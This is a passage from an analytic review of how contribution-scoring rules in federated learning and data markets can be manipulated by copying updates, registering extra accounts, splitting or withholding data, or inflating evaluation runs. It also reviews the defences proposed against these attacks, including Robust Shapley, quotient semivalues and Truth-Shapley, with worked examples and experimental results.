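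With this information the attacker can skip prediction and adjust its update until its own score stops rising (self-improvement) or a chosen rival's score stops falling (targeted decrease). The experiments used five clients, plain federated averaging and ten repetitions, with GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out as the scores. The data were census records (ADULT) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Self-improvement needed the whole validation set, and memory limits restricted it to ADULT. For targeted decrease, 1 to 3 per cent of the validation set was enough.

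The table shows how much the attack changed the attacker's score (self-improvement) or the rival's score (targeted decrease) when it ran over all the tested rounds, with the spread across repetitions. Percentages are relative to the score without an attack.

| Attack and data | GTG-Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, ADULT, similar clients | 0.0044 ± 0.0011 (236% ± 80) | 0.0037 ± 0.0005 (2,120% ± 1,556) |
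| Self-improvement, ADULT, differing clients | 0.020 ± 0.013 (39% ± 30) | 0.0078 ± 0.0017 (3,862% ± 762) |
| Targeted decrease, ADULT, similar clients | 0.0023 ± 0.0021 (170% ± 170) | 0.0021 ± 0.0020 (520% ± 360) |
| Targeted decrease, ADULT, differing clients | 0.053 ± 0.033 (90% ± 40) | 0.26 ± 0.03 (26,300% ± 16,800) |
| Targeted decrease, Fashion-MNIST, similar clients | 1.08 ± 1.24 (96,500% ± 116,000) | 0.41 ± 0.05 (17,400% ± 13,900) |
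| Targeted decrease, Fashion-MNIST, differing clients | 1.44 ± 0.65 (3,600% ± 1,900) | 0.86 ± 0.12 (6,300% ± 3,700) |

For targeted decrease, the paper prints its percentages in units of 100, so the table here multiplies them by 100. Only that reading fits the absolute changes. The percentages are so large mostly because the starting scores are close to zero. A leave-one-out score that rises by 0.004 from 0.0002 has increased by 2,000%, but the client may still receive very little, so the absolute changes are a safer guide.

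Pejo and colleagues tested whether self-improvement attacks raised the attacker's score, both round by round and overall, and found a statistically significant increase in every case but one. When the clients held similar data, the attacker's gain had little effect on the other clients' leave-one-out scores, but under GTG-Shapley it often came with losses for them.

Targeted decrease was less dependable and much more conspicuous. With similar clients on ADULT, most of the changes were not significant, because an update that hurts one client's score tends to hurt everyone's when their data look alike. A rival with distinctive data was easier to target. But the attacker's own score fell by more than its target's in every setting, and under GTG-Shapley the uninvolved clients often gained. The attack therefore makes no sense for a client that wants only a larger payment, though a bank in a consortium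 of competitors might use it if hurting a rival mattered more than its own share. Repeating the attack made the model's loss diverge, so a server that tracks the loss should notice.

### Does a helpful update deserve payment?

Self-improvement lowers the loss, so the attacker supplies better updates by the measure that everyone agreed on. Pejo and colleagues therefore argue that the attacker "does deserve the elevated score", a conclusion many consortium members would dislike. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they call self-improvement insidious and treat it as an attack on the fairness of the rewards.

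There is a reasonable case for paying clients who build their updates to earn a high score. A consortium that sells a model earns money from the model's quality, and its customers do not ask how a client arrived at its update. Using what others have learned is not in itself cheating, because every honest client starts each round from a model that the whole group built. If a client notices that the server takes steps that are too small and sends an update that corrects for this, it has improved the model by finding something the others missed.

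Under the symmetry axiom, a client that copies an update takes credit from the clients that produced it. Suppose two hospitals train on their own patients and arrive at the same useful update, so that any coalition with at least one of them is worth 1. Each hospital gets 1/2. Now a third client reproduces the update from information it received during training. Its update alone is also worth 1, so it isn't a null player. The three clients are interchangeable in every coalition, so symmetry gives each of them 1/3. The model is still worth 1, but each hospital has lost 1/6 to a client that did no training. A data owner could also reduce the others' shares by registering copies of itself, but here the copier is a separate party using other people's work.

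A defender of payment can correctly reply that the second hospital was redundant too. It added nothing once the first had joined, yet nobody would call it a free-rider. The final model's quality therefore cannot settle the matter. The second hospital differs from the copier in what it could have done alone. It would still have had its update if the first hospital had stayed away, while the copier would have had nothing to reproduce.

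So the dispute is over the worth of the copier by itself. In the per-round game it is 1, because the copier's update works when the server tests it. If v instead measures what a coalition could achieve from its own data, it is 0. The copier then adds nothing to any coalition, so it gets nothing under the null player axiom, and the hospitals get 1/2 each.

For ACE, the case against payment seems stronger than the case for it. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy to the attacker replacing an update from poor data with one that carries information from clients with better data, which implies that those clients supplied the improvement. As with a replay, the server could also make the same prediction itself. If the practice spreads, less new data reaches the model, because more clients predict instead of training.

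Self-improvement raises a different problem because its extra information comes from the validation set, which the server or the consortium owns and could have trained on directly. An update fitted to that set may also do better on its cases than on new patients, and only a test on data the attacker has never seen would show how much of the gain is real. A client that invented a better training method without access to the validation set would have a good claim to a reward, but it would make more sense to pay for the method once than to give the client a data owner's share in every round.

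"As good or better" also depends on what the consortium measures. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored clients separately for accuracy, equal treatment of groups, tolerance of random noise and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model. With 20 clients, every correlation between the accuracy ranking and the other rankings was below 0.1 in size. With four clients, about two thirds of the correlations were above 0.1 in size and some were clearly negative, though rankings of four are noisy. On CIFAR-10, tolerance of noise and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model both fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 while accuracy rose.

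A crafted update that improves validation loss could therefore leave the model worse in ways that neither attack study measured. The same results make it harder to dismiss a client with a low accuracy score, because its data may be keeping the model fair or stable. Scoring several qualities would not necessarily stop a predictor, however, because its update imitates the group's and may share the group's other qualities.

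### Changes to the game and the payment rule

A consortium that sides with the hospitals could give up symmetry. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) relaxes that axiom for valuing training data. A rule of this kind might average only over joining orders in which the sources of an update come before its copies. In the hospital example, that leaves two orders. The copier comes last and adds nothing in both, so the hospitals get 1/2 each. The server would still have to detect which of the three identical updates was the copy.

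The retraining game needs no such knowledge, but it has the same limits against predictions as against replays.

Most published defences protect other parts of the process. In February 2026, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues proposed two scores, one of which stops clients from reporting their own results, but both assume that clients train honestly and send genuine updates. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) defends against clients that inflate their own or each other's scores in networks without a central server. *Breaking Robustness* (2025), another study of free-rider attacks on contribution scores, lists defences as future work.

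The server could also predict the next global model, as the attacker does, and pay clients only for improvement beyond that prediction. A client that sends the same prediction would then earn nothing, even if its update is useful. Xu and colleagues note that some earlier defences against sabotage already have the server predict clients' models.

In the one-parameter example, though, the honest client would also earn nothing, because its +0.032 was just as predictable. Real training is less regular, and honest updates usually contain something that past models do not. But clients with typical data would lose more of their pay than a hospital with rare cases, and late in training, when little is left to learn, the rule might leave almost every client unpaid.

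## Copies and extra identities

The free-riders in the last two sections changed only what they sent. An owner who opens a second account creates a new game with one more player. Shapley payments satisfy all four axioms in both games, but no axiom relates the owner's payment in the old game to the total its accounts receive in the new one, which can be larger.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and auction theorists call it false-name bidding. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) credits John Douceur with first identifying it. Basteck and Huettner's proof of resistance to manipulation does not cover Sybil attacks, because it concerns groups that move worth around among a fixed set of players.

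### Copying data that others also hold

Suppose clinics X and Y hold equivalent scans, and either set is enough to train a model worth 1. Whichever clinic joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If X registers k accounts, each holding the same scans, the game has k + 1 players. Each is equally likely to join first, so X receives k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 with two accounts and 9/10 with nine. The model is no better, but Y's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1).

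If Y opens as many accounts as X, both shares return to 1/2, but the evaluator has far more coalitions to evaluate. Ten clients with two accounts each form more than a million coalitions, compared with 1,024 if each has one account.

Copying also increases a contributor's share when the data only partly overlap. In the earlier game where C's database contained everything B had, B received 1/2 and C received 3/2. If B registers its records twice, three accounts equally split the million that the shared records are worth, so B gets 2/3 and C gets 4/3.

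Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this happens in all games where a player's marginal contribution never increases as the coalition it joins gets larger, and where a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original or another copy. In these games, each further copy raises the owner's Shapley total or leaves it unchanged. The first copy brings the largest rise, and as copies are added the total approaches what the owner's data are worth alone, which is 1 for B.

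In any joining order, only the first of an owner's accounts to arrive earns anything, because the later ones are redundant. Extra accounts raise the owner's total because the first one then tends to arrive earlier, when the coalition is smaller and the data add more. In a three-player example from the paper, the copying player adds an average of 3 to the empty coalition, 2 to one other player and 1 to both. Without a copy, its Shapley value is the average of these, 2. One copy changes the weights from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises its total to 7/3.

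A null player gains nothing by creating copies of itself, because each copy also earns zero. But if the server averages updates, accounts that send zeros are not null players, because each additional one shrinks the average further.

A participant who is almost null can also earn more by opening extra accounts. If measurement noise gives each account marginal contributions of up to e, one account can earn at most e, but k accounts sending different noise can together earn up to k × e. A server that raises negative payments to zero would make this easier, because accounts with negative values would not reduce the owner's total.

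### Splitting data that belong together

An owner can also gain by splitting its data between accounts, without copying any of it. Suppose a fraud model is worth 1 if it has both X's payment records and Y's list of confirmed frauds, and 0 otherwise. Whoever joins second adds 1, and each is equally likely to be second, so each gets 1/2. X now puts the payment amounts in one account and the merchant details in another, and the model needs both. The last of the three accounts to join adds 1, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/3 and X receives 2/3 in total.

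In general, if n players are all necessary, each has a Shapley value of 1/n. When one of them splits into k accounts, the game has n + k − 1 players who are all necessary, and the owner's total is k/(n + k − 1). Dividing this by 1/n gives the factor by which the payment grows:

nk ÷ (n + k − 1)

The numerator exceeds the denominator by (n − 1)(k − 1), so the owner gains from splitting whenever there are at least two players and it uses at least two accounts. With two players and two accounts, the owner's share rises by a factor of 4/3. With ten players, two accounts raise the share from 10 to 18 per cent of the income, and ten accounts raise it to 53 per cent. The timing argument applies in reverse here, because with complementary data the income is credited to the last account to arrive, and an owner with more accounts is more likely to hold that one.

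*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* shows that the raw Banzhaf value gives a different result. Each of n necessary players receives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If one owner splits into k accounts, all of them necessary, each account receives 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻², which multiplies the owner's total by k/2ᵏ⁻¹. That factor is 1 with two accounts, 3/4 with three and 1/2 with four, and it keeps falling, so the owner never gains.

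In the fraud example, the raw payments total 1 before X splits and 3/4 afterwards. If the consortium rescales them to distribute the whole income, the three accounts must receive equal amounts because they play identical roles, so X again receives 2/3.

### Why exact Shapley payment cannot resist false names

The 2026 paper uses the fraud example to prove that no payment rule can both give every registered account exactly its Shapley value in the game the accounts form and guarantee that an owner never gains by replacing one account with several. In the game with X and Y, a rule that pays Shapley values must pay X 1/2. If X replaces its account with two, the rule must pay each of the three accounts 1/3, so X receives 2/3.

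A consortium could not rule out the example as exotic, because adding data never lowers a coalition's value and every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. The theorem assumes that extra accounts cost nothing and that the rule can depend only on the accounts. A server that knows who owns each account can treat X's two accounts as one player.

An older and stronger result comes from *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005), which uses the same pair of games to show that no rule can treat symmetric players equally, share out the whole income and resist false names. The first two conditions alone fix the payments at 1/2 each in the first game and 1/3 each in the second. The proof uses neither the null player axiom nor additivity, so dropping either would not help. Equal division fails in the same way.

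Suppose instead that each extra account costs its owner c. With n necessary players, going from k accounts to k + 1 raises the owner's total by

(n − 1) ÷ [(n + k − 1)(n + k)]

and the owner stops when this falls below c. In the fraud example the second account is worth 1/6 of the income, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20. If the income is 3 million and each account costs 300,000, X opens a second account, which brings in 500,000, but not a third, which would bring in 250,000.

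With ten necessary players, a second account brings in about 8.2 per cent of the income, while an honest member earns 10 per cent. A fee high enough to deter second accounts would therefore take more than four fifths of an honest member's pay if the consortium charged it for every account, including the first. Checking company registrations is a better deterrent, since an honest member goes through it once, while a cheat has to create a convincing company for each account. Douceur argued that distributed systems cannot prevent multiple identities without a trusted authority or some scarce resource.

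Yokoo and colleagues suggest that computational difficulty is another barrier to using false names. When payments follow the Shapley value, deciding whether an owner can gain from false names is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This probably offers little protection for training data. Han and colleagues proved that, where returns diminish, an exact copy never lowers an owner's total, so the owner doesn't need to calculate anything before copying its data.

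### Merging accounts and withholding data

Several owners can also pose as one. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a model needs resource a and either b or c. Resource a could be a set of scans, and b and c two equivalent sets of diagnoses for them. If three different hospitals hold these resources, the Shapley values are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c. If the holders of b and c register as one hospital, that hospital and the holder of a are both necessary, so each gets 1/2. The combined share of the two hospitals rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because they no longer compete with each other. An owner who already held both b and c would lose by splitting, so using false names does not increase an owner's share in every game.

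To remove the effect of both splitting and merging, Yokoo and colleagues consider treating each resource as a player and paying each owner the sum of its resources' Shapley values. Payments then don't depend on which account holds which resource. But an owner can receive more by contributing less. A hospital that holds b and c receives 1/3 under this rule. If it hides c, only a and b remain, both are necessary, and it receives 1/2.

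Their own proposal, the anonymity-proof core, adds the requirement that no one gain by hiding a resource. It also requires that no group of resources receive less than it could earn alone. In the example, a could earn 1 with either b or c, so only giving everything to a satisfies both requirements. The holder of b and c has no reason to hide either one, because it gets nothing either way. In some games with four or more resources, no rule meets all the requirements. A relaxed version always exists, but it may leave some group better off on its own.

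### How withholding data can make a rival a null player

Rules that pay for each resource separately can violate the null player axiom. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with four datasets, a, b, c and d. A model is worth 1 if it has both a and b or both c and d, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each dataset has a Shapley value of 1/4. If one hospital owns a, b and c and another owns d, the first gets 3/4. The second gets 1/4, even though the first already has a and b, so d adds no value.

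If the first hospital withholds c, d has no partner and becomes a null player. The first hospital then gets the whole 1 for a and b, and the second hospital gets nothing, even though its data has not changed.

No adjustment to the weights can fix this. Suppose a rule shares out the full income, pays null players zero and never rewards hiding a dataset. Someone who owned any three of the four datasets could hide one of them so that the dataset they don't own becomes a null player, and then collect the full income of 1. To avoid rewarding this, the rule must pay at least 1 in total for any three datasets when all four are present. Adding up these payments over the four possible groups of three counts each dataset three times, so three times the total payment must be at least 4. The total must therefore be at least 4/3, but the model is worth only 1.

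Ohta and colleagues replace the ordinary null player axiom with a weaker one, which guarantees a dataset zero only if it is null in the game with every dataset that could ever take part. They also have to weaken symmetry and additivity. Their rule, the anonymity-proof Shapley value, calculates Shapley values once for that complete game, then divides the actual income among the datasets present in proportion to those values.

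When c is missing, a, b and d each receive 1/3. The first hospital gets 2/3, less than the 3/4 it would have received by contributing everything, so it no longer gains by hiding c. But d receives a third of the income even though it adds nothing to any model the three datasets can produce. In random games with three to twelve resources, the rule's payments differed from ordinary Shapley payments by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

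A training consortium would struggle to apply this rule because the evaluator must know in advance which datasets might exist and what every combination of them is worth. The model also assumes that each resource is unique and that nobody can claim one they don't have. Copied records violate the uniqueness assumption, and Yokoo and colleagues, who introduced this model, left the problem of copies for later work.

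### Payment rules that resist copying

To deter copying, *A Marketplace for Data* reduces a seller's Shapley payment according to how similar its data are to everyone else's. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, object that honest sellers lose money too. Suppose a market halves an account's payment once for each other account with identical data. Clinics X and Y, whose scans are equivalent, would get 1/4 each instead of 1/2, although neither had copied anything. If X registered twice, its two accounts would get only 1/6 between them, so the rule discourages copying. But half of the income is unpaid even when both clinics are honest.

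Ohrimenko and colleagues make every participant both a buyer and a seller. Each one pays for the joint model's improvement over its own model, and the market divides these payments by Shapley value. A coalition's worth is the score of its model plus the improvement that model brings each member. Anyone who enters a copy must pay for the improvement a second time.

X and Y hold complementary data, so a model trained on either one's data alone scores 0 and a model trained on both scores 1. Under the rule, each pays 1 and gets 1 back. If X enters an exact copy of its data under a second account, the three payments total 3. Each of X's accounts gets 5/24 of that total, or 0.625, so X pays 2 and receives 1.25. Y pays 1 and receives 1.75.

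Their theorem that copying never benefits the copier assumes that duplicates leave the trained model unchanged and that a dataset adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a small one. The second condition is the opposite of diminishing returns, which usually make copying worthwhile, though they note that it is not strictly necessary. In a test with handwritten digits, one party held images of 0 and 8, and another held 2 and 8 and entered up to four extra copies of its data. The copier's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell when v was accuracy, but the two parties' values stayed equal under the new v. The design suits hospitals that all want the model, but not a data seller with no use for it or a consortium whose income comes from outside customers.

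Han and colleagues instead change the weights in the Shapley formula. They prove that, in games with diminishing returns, a semivalue resists any number of copies if and only if copying never shifts the owner's weight towards small coalitions. Raw Banzhaf and leave-one-out meet this condition. The Robust Shapley value they propose also meets it, by keeping Shapley's weights for large coalitions and reducing those for small ones. With three players, it halves the weight for joining the empty coalition.

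The table applies these rules to the two examples. In the first, X and Y hold equivalent data and X registers a copy. In the second, X and Y hold complementary data and X splits its data in two.

| Rule | X copies: X's total | X copies: Y's payment | X splits: X's total | X splits: Y's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/4 | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/4 |
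| Rescaled Banzhaf | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 |
| Robust Shapley | 1/2 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/6 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Robust Shapley and leave-one-out make copying data unprofitable, but splitting it between accounts remains at least as profitable as before. Raw Banzhaf makes both unprofitable, but either one still halves Y's payment. A company could therefore use a second account to hurt a competitor at no cost to itself.

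An owner might add a little noise to its copies so that the server does not recognise them. Han and colleagues show that this gains the owner little more than exact copying. If a noisy copy adds at most ε to the value of any coalition that already contains another copy, k extra noisy copies bring the owner at most (k + 1) × ε more than k extra exact copies would.

Another approach does not use v. According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), a 2021 method by Xu, Wu, Foo and Low (not the Xu who is first author of *ACE*) values a dataset by its "volume", a measure of how varied its records are. The survey defines volume as the determinant of the dataset's Gram matrix, the data matrix multiplied by its own transpose. The idea is that copying adds no variety.

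However, the plain determinant rises with copies. Two records with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a determinant of 1, and the same two records entered twice have a determinant of 4. Any method based on it therefore has to merge or discount repeated records first. Volume needs no validation data, so the result doesn't depend on the evaluator's choice of test, but variety is a poor guide to usefulness. Random numbers are varied too, and the determinant of the features is the same whether the labels are right or wrong.

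### Paying by the record

Lee and colleagues return to the idea of making the smallest units the players. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call splitting a dataset among several companies a "shell company attack". They prove that, when records are random draws from one source, splitting raises the owner's expected total if the average model quality Ū(s) with s records satisfies

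Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0

Splitting records across accounts can raise a contributor's total Shapley value when the gains from extra records shrink more and more slowly, as they typically do on a learning curve that levels off. For example, suppose a model is worth 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 with zero, one, two and three records. If X has two records, Y has one, and each owner counts as one player, their Shapley values are 0.5625 and 0.3125. If X puts each record in its own account, the three accounts are interchangeable, so X gets two thirds of 0.875, or about 0.583.

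Lee and colleagues add a faithfulness axiom, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other records are grouped. Only one rule satisfies both this axiom and versions of the four Shapley axioms for groups. It calculates a Shapley value for every record and gives each owner the sum for their records. X gets 0.583 whether it has one account or two. In effect, an honest X gets what it could have gained by splitting, and Y gets less.

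Yokoo and colleagues considered this rule in 2005 for resources rather than records. An owner may still gain by hiding records. An owner can also gain by copying them, since the axiom assumes a fixed set of records. If X and Y hold one equivalent record each and X submits its record twice, X gets 2/3 of the total.

The rule also has a weaker null player axiom. It guarantees an owner zero only if none of its records, alone or together, adds anything to any coalition of other records. Suppose X holds a good dataset and a corrupted one that cancels it out, while Y has a dataset that gives a model worth 1 whatever else the coalition contains. X's good dataset is worth 1 on its own, but its two datasets together are worth 0, so X as a whole adds nothing, with or without Y. If the three datasets are the players, however, the good one earns 1/3 and the corrupted one −1/6, so X receives 1/6 of the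 income.

Calculating a value for every record takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues reduce it by directly estimating the sum of an owner's record values. If the owner holds a fixed fraction of the n records, the number of model evaluations grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n² for estimating each record's value and adding them up. With a million records, that still means training a very large number of models. In federated learning, the clients would also have to help with the calculation.

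### Grouping similar data

The "quotient" rules in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* deal with copies before calculating payments. The server links records that appear to be the same or variants of each other and treats each connected group as one cluster. It then reduces each cluster to a standard version, for instance by deleting duplicates, so that ten copies of a record don't get ten times the weight in training. The clusters become the players, and any semivalue can score them. The server then divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that contributed to it.

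The paper proves that an owner gains nothing from extra accounts if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and the last step gives the owner's accounts the same total share as one honest account would get.

The second condition is hard to meet. If X and Y have equivalent scans and X registers twice, all three accounts belong to one cluster worth 1. Dividing the payment equally among accounts gives X 2/3, as before. Dividing by the number of distinct records works only if the server has a fixed rule for who owns a record that several accounts submit. The server can't determine ownership from the data, because two accounts with identical records could belong to one owner or to two independent ones.

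The main experiment used eight data providers with 60 synthetic records each. One provider manipulated its accounts, and the paper reports the ratio of its total payment to what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs. The last column shows the results when the server knows who owns each account.

| Manipulation | Shapley by account | Raw Banzhaf by account | Quotient Shapley, clusters by similarity | Quotient Shapley, owners known |
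|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts with different records | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering removes the gain from copies but has no effect on splitting different records among accounts. If an owner divides 60 different records among three accounts, no record in one account is a copy or variant of a record in another. Three small honest providers could have submitted the same files, so only outside evidence can connect the accounts, such as payment details, licences, login patterns or checks on who owns the companies.

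Lowering the similarity threshold to catch splits makes the problem worse. At a cosine similarity of 0.85, the server merged records from unrelated providers, and the splitter's ratio rose from 1.60 to 1.84 because several accounts then claimed equal shares of clusters that belonged partly to others. In a test on near-copies with deliberately faulty clustering, wrongly linking 40 per cent of unrelated pairs raised the ratio to 2.46, compared with 1.71 with no defence. Missing 40 per cent of the true links raised it only to 1.13. Dividing by records instead of accounts considerably reduced the damage from wrong links.

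The right threshold also depends on the kind of data. On one set of photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain. On news articles, 0.90 and below worked, while 0.95 and above gave a ratio of 1.78, slightly worse than the 1.72 without any defence. The paper proposes a way to predict a safe range from the data beforehand and tests it on a new set of photographs. The prediction held, but plain Shapley payment already had a ratio of 1.00 there, so there was no gain to remove. The test therefore shows which thresholds do harm, but not whether the method stops an attack on unfamiliar data.

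Combining clustering with payment by the record could address both copying and splitting. A server could merge copies into clusters, calculate a Shapley value for each cluster, and pay each owner the sum for its clusters. Extra copies would create no new players, and dividing different records among several accounts would not change the sum, so the server would not need to detect the split. The paper describes this combination for Shapley values but does not test it, and the server would still need a rule for dividing the payment when a cluster has several owners. An owner could still raise its payment by withholding data, as the hospital with b and c did.

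## False reports while coalitions are being evaluated

The retraining game deals with replayed updates only if clients behave the same way in the extra runs as in the main one. To measure what B and C could have built without A, the server has to have them train a model together after the joint model is finished, and it can't see what data they use. A client can therefore use one dataset for the joint model and a better one for the runs that determine its pay.

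### A null player with a good solo run

Suppose client i has worthless data and client j has good data, so v(i) = 0 and v(j) = v(ij) = 1. With two clients, the Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = ½ × v(i) + ½ × [v(ij) − v(j)]

Client i adds nothing to either coalition, so its payment is 0. Suppose that when the server asks i to train alone, i borrows a decent dataset for that run and its model scores 0.8. Then i's payment rises to 0.4 and j's falls from 1 to 0.6, although the joint model hasn't changed. The payments still satisfy the null player axiom, because i is not a null player in the game that the server recorded.

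Client i may not need to borrow data, because it received the joint model at the end of training. It could submit that model as the result of its solo run, or train on examples that the joint model has labelled. Its recorded worth could then reach 1 and its payment 1/2. In the earlier retraining example, a replayer earned nothing on its own because it had nothing to replay, but it does have something to replay once it has the finished model.

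### Which runs to inflate and which to spoil

In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, Shuyuan Zheng and colleagues extend this trick to every linear score, meaning every score that satisfies additivity and scales with v. Any such score is a weighted sum of the coalitions' worths:

φᵢ(v) = Σ βᵢ(S) × v(S)

The weight βᵢ(S) is the score client i would get in a game where coalition S is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Any game is a linear combination of such games, so the formula follows from linearity. A client can raise its score by inflating runs with a positive weight and spoiling runs with a negative one.

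If each client is a single player, the Shapley weights are positive for every coalition that contains i and negative for the rest. Client i takes no part in the runs with negative weights, so it only ever wants to inflate. Zheng and colleagues study a finer game, in which the players are blocks of data and each client receives the sum of its blocks' values. Some runs then use only part of a client's data. If the client owns m of the n blocks, and a coalition of s blocks includes k of them, its weight is

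βᵢ(S) = (k × n − m × s) × (s − 1)! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

for every coalition except the empty and the full one. The sign depends only on the first bracket. It is positive if the client owns a larger share of the coalition's blocks than of all the blocks, and negative if it owns a smaller share.

The earlier example with three records shows the effect. A model is worth 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875 with one, two or three records. X owns x1 and x2, Y owns y, and each record is a player.

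| Coalition | x1 | x2 | y | x1, x2 | x1, y | x2, y | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in X's payment | +1/6 | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | +2/3 |
| True worth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Worth after X's false reports | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

When the server asks X to train on x1 alone, X uses both of its records. When the server asks for x1 together with Y's record, X corrupts its own data until the model is no better than one trained on Y's record alone. X's payment rises from 0.583 to 0.75, and Y's falls from 0.292 to 0.125.

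A block's leave-one-out score depends on the run without that block, and the block's owner takes part in that run with its other blocks. X's leave-one-out total is 0.25 when it is honest. If X spoils the two runs that each lack one of its records, its total triples to 0.75.

When scores don't share out an exact total, as with the Banzhaf value, the same false report can also raise the other clients' scores. If the consortium divides its income in proportion to the scores, the attacker may then gain nothing. Zheng and colleagues' attacker therefore inflates or spoils a run only if doing so does not raise the others' total score.

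Keeping the coalition secret gives limited protection, because the server still has to tell X which of its own blocks to use. Suppose X must train on x1 and doesn't know whether Y is taking part. The two possible weights, +1/6 and −1/6, cancel, so X can't use the sign rule to decide what to do. But X can use both records every time. The extra record adds 0.25 to a model trained on one record and only 0.125 to a model trained on two, so X's payment still rises, to 0.625. In plain federated averaging, X could also check whether the model that comes back after the first round is identical to the one it sent, which would mean that X is alone.

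### What the attack earned in experiments

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, covered three ways of dividing data among clients. In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same kind of information about different cases. In vertical learning, they hold different information about the same cases, as a bank and a shop with some of the same customers would. Hybrid learning mixes the two. The table gives the change in the attacker's score.

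| Setting | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Truth-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | +139% | +53,265% | 0 |
| Vertical | +106% | +5,539% | 0 |
| Hybrid | +210% | +9,738% | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley as a remedy. A 210 per cent rise roughly triples a payment. Starting scores close to zero, as in Pejo and colleagues' experiments, inflate the leave-one-out percentages, the largest of which corresponds to a factor of about 534.

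The May 2025 revision tests only the horizontal setting, but more thoroughly. It covers three training methods and seven tasks, including bank marketing, apartment rents, images and news articles. Three clients hold nine to eleven blocks of data in total, so the server needs at least 510 models besides the joint one. The attacker inflates a run's result by training on all of its data instead of its assigned blocks, and spoils it by flipping the features of its records.

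The training method determines what the server could notice. In federated averaging, the server receives only the returned model. In SplitFed, clients send a processed version of every record, so the server could count the records. The attacker avoids this check by shuffling all its data into new blocks of the original sizes, so that each block resembles its whole dataset. In FedMD, the third method, clients send predictions on a shared public dataset, which reveal little about their training data.

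The revision also changes the yardstick, to a symmetric percentage that compares the change with the average of the old and new values and can't exceed 200. On this scale, +77 means that a score has grown to about 2.25 times its old size. These are averages over all 21 combinations of task and method:

| | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Beta-Shapley | Banzhaf | Truth-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
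| Attacker's score | +77 | +97 | +85 | +51 | 0 |
| Other clients' total score | −90 | 0 | −35 | −71 | 0 |
| Loss of model quality when the server keeps only blocks with above-average scores | 8.27% | 6.35% | 6.20% | 5.27% | 0 |

The attacker's Shapley value rose in every combination, by between 48 and 120. The last row covers data selection, where the server uses the scores to choose which blocks to train on next time. Overvalued blocks displace better ones, which harms everyone who uses the next model.

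### How Truth-Shapley works

X gained from its false reports in the example because the server scored runs in which X used only some of its data. Zheng and colleagues therefore look for scores that give such runs no weight in a client's total. Runs with all of a client's data may still count, provided that a better model in those runs never lowers the client's own score or raises the others' total. They conclude that if the scores must also divide the full value of the joint model among the clients, each client's total can depend only on coalitions of complete datasets.

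Truth-Shapley meets this condition by applying the Shapley formula twice. First, it treats each client with its complete dataset as one player, which gives every client a total. As before, X gets 0.5625 and Y gets 0.3125.

The second step divides X's total between its blocks. The players are now X's blocks, and the value of a group of blocks is what X would have received in the first step by contributing only that group. With one record, X would have received ½ × (0.5 + 0.75 − 0.5) = 0.375. Each record therefore adds 0.375 if it comes first and 0.1875 if it comes second, and receives the average, about 0.281.

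Truth-Shapley is efficient and linear. It gives equal totals to clients who contribute equally, and equal totals to equally useful blocks of the same client. It also satisfies the dummy axiom for both clients and blocks, under which a player who always adds exactly its stand-alone worth receives that worth. The null player axiom is the special case in which that worth is zero. Truth-Shapley is the only rule with all these properties, because Shapley's uniqueness theorem fixes the payments in each of its two steps. The paper states the dummy axiom for blocks in terms of v, but the proof works only if the axiom refers to the second game. If it referred to v, it would fail whenever two clients with one block each held equivalent data, because each block would be owed its full stand-alone worth and the two payments would total twice the income.

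Truth-Shapley gives up equal treatment of blocks that belong to different clients. The three records in the example are interchangeable, yet Y's record gets 0.3125 and each of X's gets 0.281.

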